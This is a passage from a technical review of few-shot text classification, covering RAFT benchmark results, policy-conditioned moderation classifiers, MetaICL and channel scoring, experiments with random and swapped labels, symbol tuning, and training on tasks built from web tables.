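The table also includes pattern-exploiting training (PET), which Schick and Schütze entered in RAFT in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021). PET turns each text into a sentence with a gap, such as a question followed by "Answer: ___", and fine-tunes a model to fill the gap with a word that stands for the right class. It repeats this with several wordings, and the resulting models together label the unlabelled texts. A final classifier then learns from those labels. Schick and Schütze used ALBERT, which has a fiftieth as many parameters as T0 and had no multi-task prompted training.

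| Job | People | GPT-3, 175 billion | PET | T-Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drug effects in medical reports | 83.0 | 68.6 | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Bank customers' questions (77 classes) | 60.7 | 29.9 | 59.3 | 69.5 |
| AI papers that mention harmful uses | 85.7 | 67.9 | 85.7 | 83.3 |
| Reading level of news articles | 64.6 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| Legal sentences that overrule a precedent | 91.7 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
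| Type of semiconductor organisation | 90.8 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 91.5 |
| Papers to include in a systematic review | 46.8 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Research on AI safety | 60.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 | 73.6 |
| Unfair terms of service | 62.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 75.0 |
| Hateful tweets | 72.2 | 52.6 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Complaints in tweets | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| **Average** | **73.5** | **62.7** | **69.6** | **75.8** |

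*Macro F1 × 100, 2021 and 2022.*

T-Few was the first system to beat the crowd workers on average, though it scored below them on four tasks. Its largest leads were on AI safety research and unfair terms of service, where crowd workers without specialist knowledge are a weak baseline.

Every model had trouble classifying hateful tweets, and T-Few scored nearly 14 points below the crowd workers. T-Few's low score may be partly because T0's training deliberately left out hate speech, but GPT-3 and PET did worse. On the systematic review task, 49 of the 50 labelled examples had the same label, and no method learned much. Always predicting the more common class scored 49.3, which was higher than the crowd workers' score. GPT-3 also struggled with long texts, which had to fit into its 2,048-token window, and with the 77 banking categories, at least 27 of which had no labelled example. Liu and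 colleagues also adapted T-Few for the banking task by dropping the unlikelihood loss, which used too much memory, and listing all the labels in the prompt.

GPT-3 averaged 29.2 zero-shot, below the 33.1 from always choosing the most common class. A BART model trained on a single inference dataset scored 38.2 zero-shot, so training on one other task was not enough to make a useful classifier.

T-Few's 6-point lead over PET doesn't measure the value of multi-task training either, because the two also differ in model size and method. Iyer and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, comparing a small OPT model's RAFT results before and after such training, and found a gain of about 7 points.

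### Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers in 2025 and 2026

With enough labelled data, small fine-tuned models still often match or beat much larger prompted ones. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fully fine-tuned BERT-family models with zero-shot and few-shot prompting of models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency.

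How prompted models compare with fine-tuned ones depends on the task. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most models prompted without examples matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment. The fine-tuned models beat most of the prompted ones on genre and topic, where the categories follow specific written guidelines. Most readers of reviews know roughly what "favourable" means, but an annotation project's definition of a genre may exist only in its guidelines and labels.

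These studies don't show which method to choose with 50 examples, because their comparisons aren't few-shot. The sentiment model, for instance, had learned from a large hand-labelled dataset. Prompted models have also improved since these studies.

The two approaches combine well. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa classified survey responses and passed a response to GPT-3.5 only when its confidence was below 0.5. Together, the two models reached an F1 of 97.5 per cent at 4.4 per cent of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for every response. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the saving is more interesting than the score.

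### Policies the classifier was not trained on

Content moderation is a good test of transfer to new label definitions, because every platform has its own rules. Several recent classifiers take these rules as part of the prompt. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a product reviews site that wants to screen for reviews that look fake.

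Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, on policies that contradict one another. For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones. For some kinds they also made small variants, for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups. The same post can violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so a model that has learned only what hate speech usually looks like will often be wrong. The researchers tested CoPE on posts and policy variants held out of training.

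| Kind of harm | CoPE, 9 billion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |
| Hate speech, public ETHOS dataset | 84 | 84 | 74 |

*F1 in per cent, 2025.*

CoPE's lead over GPT-4o disappears on ETHOS, the only test in the table that came from outside the project. In the other tests, as in the training data, a tool based on GPT-4 produced most of the labels and people corrected them, so CoPE could have learned that tool's labelling patterns. The unseen policies were also variants of the seven training topics, so testing on them is closer to using a held-out dataset than a held-out task. Chakrabarti and colleagues report no separate score for the policies used in training and no score for Gemma 2 before training.

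*PolicyMem* (2026) directly compares seen and unseen policies. It uses five taxonomies (sets of safety categories), training a classifier on four at a time and testing it on the fifth. The average AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one, fell only slightly, from 0.958 for taxonomies used in training to 0.930 for those left out. However, the tests on left-out taxonomies also removed those taxonomies' policies from the system's memory, so it recognised unsafe cases by their resemblance to other taxonomies' policies. The classifier had transferred a general idea of unsafe content, which works as long as a new platform's rules resemble the old ones.

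*AdaGuard* (2026) tests rule-following more strictly, since its 8-billion-parameter model has to name every rule that a text breaks. The model identified the complete set in 77.1 per cent of cases on its developers' own benchmark and in 70.7 per cent on DynaBench, a different collection of user-defined rules. Some of the 6-point drop may come from a difference in difficulty between the benchmarks rather than from unfamiliar rules.

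The best evidence for the effect of the training itself is OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), because it includes the models before they learned to classify by policy. Its internal test counts an answer as correct only if the labels under all the supplied policies are right. On that test, the larger model rose from 32.5 to 46.3 per cent, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2. The gain on two public moderation datasets was only about 2.5 points. OpenAI does not state whether the internal test's policies also appeared in training. It does say that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

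A classifier can score well on a new policy while ignoring much of it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking texts that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which makes "safe" the right answer. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its answer to "safe" in 64 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned first. *DynaGuard* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter classifier trained specifically on user-defined policies, did so in only 36 per cent. Deleting every rule made DynaGuard call almost everything safe, so it did need some policy. But it often kept enforcing a deleted rule, much as T0 had kept judging entailment when the prompt asked about grammar.

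## MetaICL: training a model to learn from examples in its prompt

T-Few needs a separate half-hour of training for every new task. *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) does all the training beforehand, on prompts containing solved examples from many other tasks. Someone with sixteen labelled messages then only has to paste them in front of the message to classify. The method raised scores on most of the datasets tested. Later experiments suggest that the trained model makes surprisingly little use of the examples' labels.

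### Training on whole prompts

Each training step works like this:

1. Pick one of the training tasks at random.
2. Draw k + 1 labelled examples (x₁, y₁) to (x₍k+1₎, y₍k+1₎) from it.
3. Join them into one text, stop before the last answer, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of that answer.

The quantity to maximise is therefore

$$\log P(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}).$$

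The first k answers only provide context and don't count towards the loss. Setting k to 0 gives ordinary multi-task training, which serves as a baseline. At test time the prompt has the same layout, with k examples of the new task followed by the item to classify. Rank classification then picks the answer.

Min and colleagues put 16 examples in each prompt (k = 16) and used no templates or instructions. Each example consists of the input text, a line break and the dataset's own label, such as "not_entailment". The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 770 million parameters, and training took 4.5 hours on eight GPUs. The question-answering examples in the test sets average about 79 tokens, so 16 of them plus the test question come to over 1,300 tokens. This exceeds GPT-2's window of 1,024, and the program cuts off the earliest text.

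### Direct and channel scoring

Rank classification as described so far is direct scoring: it compares P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. Channel scoring compares P(x | y), the probability of the input given each label. The two are connected by Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

P(x) is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the choice. If one also assumes all labels are equally likely beforehand, P(y) doesn't affect it either, and the best label is the one with the highest P(x | y).

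Suppose a filter has to label the message "Claim your prize" as "spam" or "legitimate", and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| | spam | legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: label, given the message | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Channel: message, given the label | 0.002 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00006 | 0.0005 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.000003 |

Direct scoring favors "legitimate" by three to one, and channel scoring favors "spam" by twenty to one. By Bayes' rule, both ratios can be right only if the model gave "legitimate" sixty times the probability of "spam" before the message was taken into account. This prior may merely reflect how often the two words appear in web text, in which case it is better to ignore it, as channel scoring does. But if only one message in sixty really is spam, the prior is useful information that channel scoring discards.

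Dividing each label's probability by its probability after a neutral stub, the correction from Holtzman and colleagues, should have the same effect, since P(y | x) / P(y) equals P(x | y) / P(x). But a language model's probabilities don't have to obey Bayes' rule, and in practice the methods differ a good deal. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, tested all three on eleven classification datasets. On SST-2 with sixteen examples in the prompt, GPT-2 Large scored 58.9 per cent with direct scoring, 66.8 with the correction and 85.0 with channel scoring. With no examples the figures were 63.0, 80.3 and 77.1, so the examples helped only under channel scoring. The paper's explanation is that a channel model must account for every word of the input, so it gets more out of a few examples than a model that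 predicts only the label.

MetaICL also has a channel version, which puts each label before its text and trains the model to produce the last example's text instead of its label.

### Seven splits

Min and colleagues took 142 datasets from CrossFit's collection and from UnifiedQA, a collection of question-answering datasets, and divided them into training and test datasets in seven ways. The seven splits use 52 different test datasets. The first trains on 61 datasets with at least 10,000 examples each and tests on 26 smaller ones. The others train on classification or question answering and test on the same format, or exclude one kind of problem from training and test on it.

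| Training → test | In-context | Channel in-context | Multi-task zero-shot | MetaICL | Channel MetaICL | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning after multi-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 38.2 | 43.1 | 35.6 | 43.3 | 49.1 | 46.4 | 52.0 |
| Classification → classification | 37.4 | 46.3 | 37.3 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| Other → classification | 37.4 | 46.3 | 36.8 | 38.1 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
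| Question answering → question answering | 40.1 | 40.8 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 46.7 |
| Other → question answering | 40.1 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Other → inference | 34.0 | 39.9 | 40.7 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 57.0 |
| Other → paraphrase | 33.7 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 53.7 |

*Macro F1 for classification and accuracy for the rest, in per cent, GPT-2 Large, 2021. The two in-context columns are the base model. All methods except multi-task zero-shot use 16 examples of the new task, and the scores average five random draws of those examples.*

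In the first row, training adds 5.1 points under direct scoring and 6.0 under channel scoring. Switching the untrained model from direct to channel scoring adds 4.9 points, about as much as MetaICL's training, and requires no training. Comparing channel MetaICL (49.1) with the ordinary in-context baseline (38.2) therefore makes the effect of training look nearly twice as large as it is, because the difference includes the gain from channel scoring.

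Multi-task training without examples raised the score only slightly, from 34.8 for the base model zero-shot to 35.6. Min and colleagues note that this contrasts with the gains of T0 and FLAN, and suggest that their model was too small and their baselines were stronger.

Direct MetaICL is unreliable when the training tasks differ from the new task. After training on non-classification tasks, it scored 38.1 on classification, against 37.4 for the base model. On test datasets from subject areas absent from training, such as finance, climate and poetry, it scored 28.1, below the base model's 30.6. In the paraphrase split, its average and worst scores over the five draws were both 33.1. A two-class classifier that always gives the same answer scores about 33 on balanced data, so the model probably ignored its examples there. Channel MetaICL beat the channel baseline in all seven splits, by 1.1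 to 14.7 points.

Not all of these are strict tests of unseen tasks. In the first split, the training data includes MNLI and two hate-speech datasets, and the test data includes RTE and several more sets of hateful posts, so these held-out datasets test familiar kinds of task. The lists in the MetaICL paper's appendix also include two datasets in both training and test data. SICK, an inference dataset, is on both sides of the split meant to hold out inference, and Winogrande is on both sides of the question-answering split, under two names. SICK is only one of eight test datasets, so it can't plausibly account for all of the 14.7-point gain on inference, but the true gain may be smaller.

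The MetaICL paper also says that its trained model equals or beats GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model without this training. But with channel scoring for both, MetaICL was ahead in three splits and GPT-J in four. The results by model size are still relevant to whether small models benefit. On the first split, training raised GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from 41.5 to 46.2, while the untrained GPT-2 XL, twelve times larger, scored 43.5.

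In the first split, Channel MetaICL also beat fine-tuning on the sixteen examples, and on classification the two roughly tied. Fine-tuning a model already trained on the other tasks did better than both, as expected from CrossFit.

### Number of tasks, variety and instructions

To find out what mattered in the training data, Min and colleagues trained on ten random subsets each of 7, 15 and 30 of the 61 datasets. Scores rose with the number of datasets on average, but varied considerably between subsets of the same size. In a further analysis of 50 random subsets, the standard GLUE datasets tended to help, and datasets built to trick models, such as PAWS, tended not to. Several sentiment datasets were unusually helpful for unknown reasons, even though only three of the 26 test datasets involve sentiment.

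The MetaICL paper then compared two training collections of thirteen datasets each. One covered question answering, inference, relation extraction, sentiment and other tasks, while the other had only sentiment, topic and hate-speech classification.

| | Base model | 13 similar datasets | 13 varied datasets | All 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 38.2 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 43.3 |
| Channel scoring | 42.9 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 49.1 |

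Under direct scoring, training on thirteen varied datasets worked better than training on all 61. Ten of the 26 test datasets are multiple-choice questions, a format that the narrow set never includes, so the benefit of the varied set could come from variety itself or from covering the formats in the test. Later experiments with training tasks made from web tables showed that narrow data can match diverse data.

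Instructions mattered more than the MetaICL paper's conclusions suggest, and MetaICL training added little when the prompt included one sensible instruction. T0's prompts were available for 32 training and 12 test datasets. With an average of 8.3 instructions per training dataset, channel MetaICL rose from 42.2 to 46.9 and direct MetaICL from 40.4 to 43.2. But adding an instruction to the untrained model's sixteen-example prompt also raised its score, from 34.5 to 45.2 under direct scoring. That is 2 points above direct MetaICL and less than 2 points below the best result in the experiment.

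### How varied do the training tasks have to be?

This is hard to study with real datasets because nobody can measure the distance between tasks such as spam detection and entailment. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial tasks instead. Each task is defined by a hidden vector w of ten numbers, with length 1. Each example pairs a random vector x with the answer w·x, and the model must predict the answer for a new x from up to 50 examples. In the classification version, the answer is whether w·x is positive.

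Each task is a direction in space, so the distance between two tasks is the angle between them. Goddard and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on tasks within an angle φ of one fixed direction, then tested them on tasks in every direction. When φ was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region and badly outside it. When φ was larger, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite to the centre of the training region. In the classification version, the change came at about 135°. The change also required enough separate training tasks. With too few, the models fitted the tasks they had seen and failed on all others.

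The thresholds are less encouraging than they sound because, in ten dimensions, "varied enough" means covering nearly all directions. About 94 per cent of directions lie within 120° of a given one, and about 99 per cent lie within 135°. The threshold was also about 120° in three dimensions, where that region covers 75 per cent of directions. Goddard and colleagues also cite work in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks.

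Narrow training also has an advantage when new tasks resemble the training tasks and the prompt holds only a few examples. In that setting, the specialised models predicted tasks within their region better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting a line. They had in effect learned which answers to expect.

Two theoretical papers reach compatible conclusions for simplified models. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the model has to memorise its training tasks until a measure of task diversity passes a critical value, when it abruptly becomes able to solve new tasks from examples. This value doesn't depend on which tasks are in the test. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that diversity also speeds up training, because the model first learns the structure that tasks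 share and then picks up the differences quickly. It reports the same effects in GPT-2.

Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to images in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*. They trained a transformer on prompts of labelled pictures from 30 small datasets in ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy, leaving out one domain at a time for testing. They report that training on the small datasets could match, and sometimes beat, training on a single large collection.

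### Random labels

If MetaICL teaches a model to work out a task from examples, wrong labels in the prompt should greatly reduce its performance. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets by giving each of the sixteen examples a random label from the allowed set. They used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with direct and channel scoring.

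Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average for classification. MetaICL lost the least, between 0.1 and 0.9 points. Even when every label was wrong, it kept 92 per cent of its classification improvement over using no examples, and all of its multiple-choice improvement. Direct MetaICL kept 95 per cent of the improvement on classification when its examples were random sentences from an unrelated collection, paired at random with the task's labels. Removing either the labels or the sentences, which broke the format, lowered scores much more.

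The examples, then, mostly supplied the list of possible answers and the layout. Min, Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on solved examples makes the model rely on these even more, because they are easier to exploit than the link between inputs and labels. A model that sees film reviews marked "positive" and "negative" can infer the task from those words alone, and training rewards this shortcut as much as using the pairs.

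An appendix experiment in the MetaICL paper fits this account. Min, Lewis and colleagues replaced each label in the classification split with a random English word, so that "entailment" might become "apple". Direct MetaICL's score fell from 43.4 to 30.1, below the 36.0 expected from guessing.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged the general claim about random labels. It repeated the test on 17 classification datasets with direct scoring and plain accuracy, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels. On average, each percentage point of correct labels added about 0.3 points of accuracy, so a prompt with only wrong labels would score about 30 points lower than one with only correct labels. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the highest, on a hate-speech dataset. Averaging over datasets and using channel scoring, which is less sensitive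 to labels, had hidden this. The flattest slopes were mostly on datasets that the model could barely classify even with correct labels.

This is a good objection to the broad claim, and Min, Lyu and colleagues themselves report one case, GPT-J on financial news, where random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points. The objection doesn't apply to the MetaICL result, because the critics tested only models without such training.

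### Symbol tuning

To remove the shortcut, Min, Lewis and colleagues retrained MetaICL on a small scale with the label words in every prompt replaced at random. Its score with random label words rose from 30.1 to 43.5, while its score with the original labels fell only from 43.4 to 40.7.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to much larger models in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They took Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already trained on 1,800 tasks with instructions, and trained it further on 22 classification datasets. This training used no instructions and replaced each label with one of about 30,000 arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters. If film reviews are labelled "foo" and "bar", the model can work out what "foo" means only by comparing the reviews.

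The test used eleven datasets that were not in either round of training, several of them from RAFT. The model got four examples per class, with arbitrary labels it had never seen.

| Parameters | Real labels, with instruction | Real labels, no instruction | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
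| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

*Mean accuracy in per cent before → after symbol tuning, 2023. Guessing scores 42.4.*

With arbitrary labels, the gains are large, and the smallest model improves from chance to well above it. With real labels, which most people use, the larger models gain 1 to 2 points and the smallest loses 6 to 7. Wei, Hou and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting that overrides the small model's prior knowledge. Training on only one or two datasets made this kind of damage more likely, and adding datasets generally helped.

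The best evidence that symbol tuning teaches something general comes from tasks other than classification. On puzzles where the model must infer a rule for changing a list of numbers, such as deleting the last number, symbol tuning raised accuracy by 18.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for the largest. The training data contained no puzzles or numerical data, so this is a stricter held-out test than any of MetaICL's splits.

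### Flipped labels and the effect of post-training

Swapping the labels consistently, so that every favourable review in the prompt is marked "negative", is a harsher test than assigning them at random. A model that learns from the examples should swap its own answers too. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tried this with sixteen examples per class in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Small models gave much the same answers as before, but one large OpenAI model followed the swap, so its accuracy against the true labels dropped from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent.

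Instruction training had opposite effects on arbitrary and swapped labels. With arbitrary labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM did 9.6 points better than plain PaLM of the same size. But Flan-PaLM models of every size were worse at following swapped labels. Scored against the original labels, plain PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent because they followed the swapped ones, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below guessing. Multi-task training with ordinary labels seems to make a model better at learning from examples, but to strengthen its expectations about what the labels mean even more. Symbol tuning recovered much of the lost ability, with gains of 26 to 34 points on swapped labels, although the tuned models still did no better than guessing on average.

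Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 79.3 per cent accuracy over eight datasets with eight correct examples, and 52.8 per cent with eight examples whose labels were swapped. On SST-2 it gave the true label 47.4 per cent of the time and the swapped label 52.6 per cent, so the swapped examples had confused the model without teaching it the new rule. The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) similarly found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did worse with swapped labels, even with much longer prompts.

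Developers now put their models through far more training after pretraining than Flan-PaLM received, including training on human preferences. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this weakens learning from examples by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They found that the answer depends on what the examples do. Sometimes examples only show the model which task to do, when it can already do that task, as with sentiment. Other times they supply information the model can't have, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. The comparison covered both cases.

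On tasks of the second kind, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary ability benchmarks, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. Post-training is therefore unlikely to hurt a spam filter that uses the usual meaning of "spam", but a filter that has to learn one user's unusual definition from examples may work better on the base model.

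Other recent evidence is less consistent. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, gave five post-trained models between zero and eight examples of AG News, a four-way news-topic dataset. GPT-4o-mini improved from an F1 of 0.84 to 0.90 with eight examples, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 with none to 0.64 with two. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.86 with one example but scored 0.55 with eight. These results come from 200 articles and a fixed set of examples sorted by class, an order that could itself mislead a model, and the study includes no base models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that instruction-tuned models matched or beat their base versions on a set of school math word problems only when the prompt included solved examples.

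Sorensen and colleagues' remedy is close to MetaICL. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, many of which record one person's judgements, and trained the base models on prompts made of a description and a shuffled series of examples. The loss covers every answer in the series instead of only the last, so the model also learns how unsure to be when it has seen few examples. They dropped the description from a fifth of the prompts.

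They tested the newly trained models on multiple-choice tasks from sources left out of training. These models assigned significantly higher probability to the right answers than the base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 3, fell in 2 and stayed level in the rest, so the training improved the models' probabilities far more than their choice of label.

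## UnpredicTable: training on tasks made from web tables

MetaICL's training tasks come from a limited supply of datasets that researchers designed and people labelled. Web tables are far more plentiful, and they already have the layout of a labelled dataset, with one example per row. In *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data*, Chan, Pieler and colleagues (2022) automatically generated 413,299 training tasks from such tables. Training on 5,000 of them helped a model nearly as much as training on 40 curated datasets. But tables from a single software-support website helped more than either, which makes it hard to say what the model learns from such training.

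### From a table to a task

The method is to pick one column as the answer and predict it from the others. Google's support site, for example, has a six-row table of what website owners should do about common problems. Three of its rows, slightly shortened, are:

| If you want to | Then |
|---|---|
| Report spam | Submit a spam report. |
| Slow Google's crawling of your site | Request a change in crawl rate. |
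| Get a page removed | Submit a URL removal request. |

With "Then" as the answer column, the earlier rows become solved examples and the last row becomes the question. Each cell follows its column heading in brackets:

> [If you want to] Report spam [Then] Submit a spam report.
>
> [If you want to] Slow Google's crawling of your site [Then] Request a change in crawl rate.
>
> [If you want to] Get a page removed [Then]

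Training raises the probability of "Submit a URL removal request." Using the other column as the answer gives a second task, guessing the problem from the remedy. No answer occurs twice in this table, so the examples show the model what sort of answer to give but never the answer itself. The examples for a spam filter, by contrast, contain both possible labels.

Chan and colleagues started from 50.8 million tables in a 2015 crawl of the web. They removed about half by dropping tables with fewer than six distinct rows or fewer than two distinct columns. They also dropped tables in which at least a fifth of the tokens were numerals, proper names, symbols, punctuation or unclassifiable, many of which held only figures or junk. The 2.1 million remaining tables gave 5.6 million candidate tasks. Most of these were removed by a limit of 2,500 tasks per website, without which one college-review site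 would have supplied 41 per cent of the collection. Further filters removed tasks with only one answer, very unbalanced answers, or identical inputs with different answers.

These are text tasks in table form because of the filter on numerals. The filter would have removed a table of patients' ages and blood pressures, so the experiment does not test prediction from numerical records.

### Table tasks against curated datasets

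Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 5,000 of the tasks with MetaICL's algorithm, which took about 24 hours on one GPU. They tested this single model on MetaICL's 52 test datasets, whereas Min and colleagues trained a separate model for each split.

| Test category | Base model | Curated data from other categories | Curated data from the same category | 5,000 table tasks | Base model, channel scoring |
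|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small datasets (26) | 38.2 | 43.2 | – | 43.7 | 43.1 |
| Classification (20) | 37.4 | 38.2 | 43.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Question answering (22) | 40.2 | 38.7 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Inference (8) | 34.0 | 49.0 | – | 36.3 | 39.9 |
| Paraphrase (4) | 33.7 | 33.1 | – | 45.7 | 45.4 |

*Macro F1 or accuracy in per cent, depending on the dataset, for GPT-2 Large with labelled examples in the prompt, 2021 and 2022. All columns but the last use direct scoring. The categories overlap. For the small datasets, the curated training data are simply the larger datasets, of any kind.*

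The table tasks beat curated data from other categories in four of the five categories, by half a point on the small datasets and by more than 12 points on paraphrase. On inference they lost badly, with 36.3 against 49.0. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is a skill that reading-comprehension datasets may train and web tables do not. (The presence of SICK in both halves of that split may account for a little of the difference.)

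The last column shows Min and colleagues' scores for the untrained model with channel scoring, which compares how probable the text is under each label. These scores are within 1.5 points of the table-trained model's in four categories and 3.6 points higher on inference. On these tests, a day of training on tables helped about as much as switching to channel scoring, which requires no training. Both may correct the same fault, a tendency to favour one label whatever the input, which would explain the base model's score of 33.7 on paraphrase. In MetaICL, combining channel scoring with training on curated tasks worked better than either alone, but Chan and colleagues give no channel scores for their trained model, so it is unknown whether the same holds for tables.

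### Fewer, narrower and worse tasks

To find out why the tables helped, Chan and colleagues first varied the number of tasks, with at most ten examples per task. Training on 40 tasks, or no more than 400 examples, worked as well as training on larger samples, and scores fell with more than 5,000 tasks. This contradicts *Super-NaturalInstructions* and OPT-IML, where scores on new tasks rose with the number of training tasks. Part of the decline may come from tuning, because the learning rate and batch size were those that worked best with 5,000 tasks. The curated datasets in these comparisons had to use the same settings, which may have lowered their scores slightly.

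Variety did not seem to matter either, since taking at most one task from each website, instead of up to 2,500, made little difference. Chan and colleagues then trained on narrower data, using the tables of one website at a time, clusters of similar tasks, or single curated datasets. The results varied widely, and the best came from training on tables from Google's support site.

| Training data | Mean gain | Median gain | Test datasets improved (of 52) | Test datasets above chance (23 before training) |
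|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 table tasks | +5.6 | +2.8 | 33 | 23 |
| 40 curated datasets | +6.7 | +3.5 | 32 | 31 |
| Tables from support.google.com | +7.5 | +3.6 | 37 | 34 |

*Gains over the base model in percentage points, GPT-2 Large, 2022.*

Training on the support site's data scored 0.8 points higher than training on curated data, but some of that lead is probably luck. The site was the best of about 90 training sets, which Chan and colleagues ranked by their scores on the same 52 test datasets. Still, it is striking that one website could match 40 curated datasets.

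Training on 5,000 varied tasks raised 33 scores, but the number of datasets on which the model did better than chance stayed at 23 (last column of the table). Some of the improved scores were therefore still no better than chance. On a set of hateful comments about race, for example, the median score across all the training sets rose by 12 points to 43, where guessing gives 50. On other datasets the median ended well above chance. It rose from 13 to 42 per cent on AG News, where guessing gives 25, and from 59 to 77 on Amazon reviews, where guessing gives 50. A fifth of the test datasets accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of all improvement.

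Human judgements of which tasks would help barely predicted which ones did. Annotators sorted 2,000 tasks into three grades. A good task had to test a useful skill and give an expert enough information to answer. The lowest grade included obscure trivia and tasks where a reader could not tell if the answers had been shuffled. Chan and colleagues trained on 200 tasks of each grade, and the results for the highest and lowest grades differed by less than one point. Training on the highest grade did no better than training on a random sample.

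The ranking of individual sources was just as hard to predict. Four of the five most helpful training sets concerned software, including one about internet cookies, although none of the test datasets did. Two video-game trivia sites worked as well as the 5,000-task mixture, while Wikipedia and two exam-revision sites did worse. The two least helpful sets were both curated: PIQA, which asks about everyday physical know-how, and Yahoo Answers topics. Training on either left the model worse on average than no training. Yahoo Answers is a topic-classification dataset, as are several of the test datasets, so its failure is hard to explain if training mainly transfers shared skills.

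### Is the model only learning the format?

The best training sets Chan and colleagues used all helped most on much the same ten test datasets. Training on one software documentation website and training on one curated set of factual statements had eight of their ten biggest gains in common. The cookie tables were the best training data for both news topics and Amazon reviews. If the training taught subject matter or particular skills, different training sets should have helped with different tests. The paper concludes that the model adapts to few-shot learning in general, not to any domain.

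That conclusion could mean that the model gets better at working out a rule from examples, or that it only learns the layout, for instance that the text after the last heading should resemble the earlier answers. The results favour the second explanation. Tasks with poor or arbitrary answers trained the model as well as good ones, and MetaICL's models had performed almost as well when Min and colleagues gave the examples random labels.

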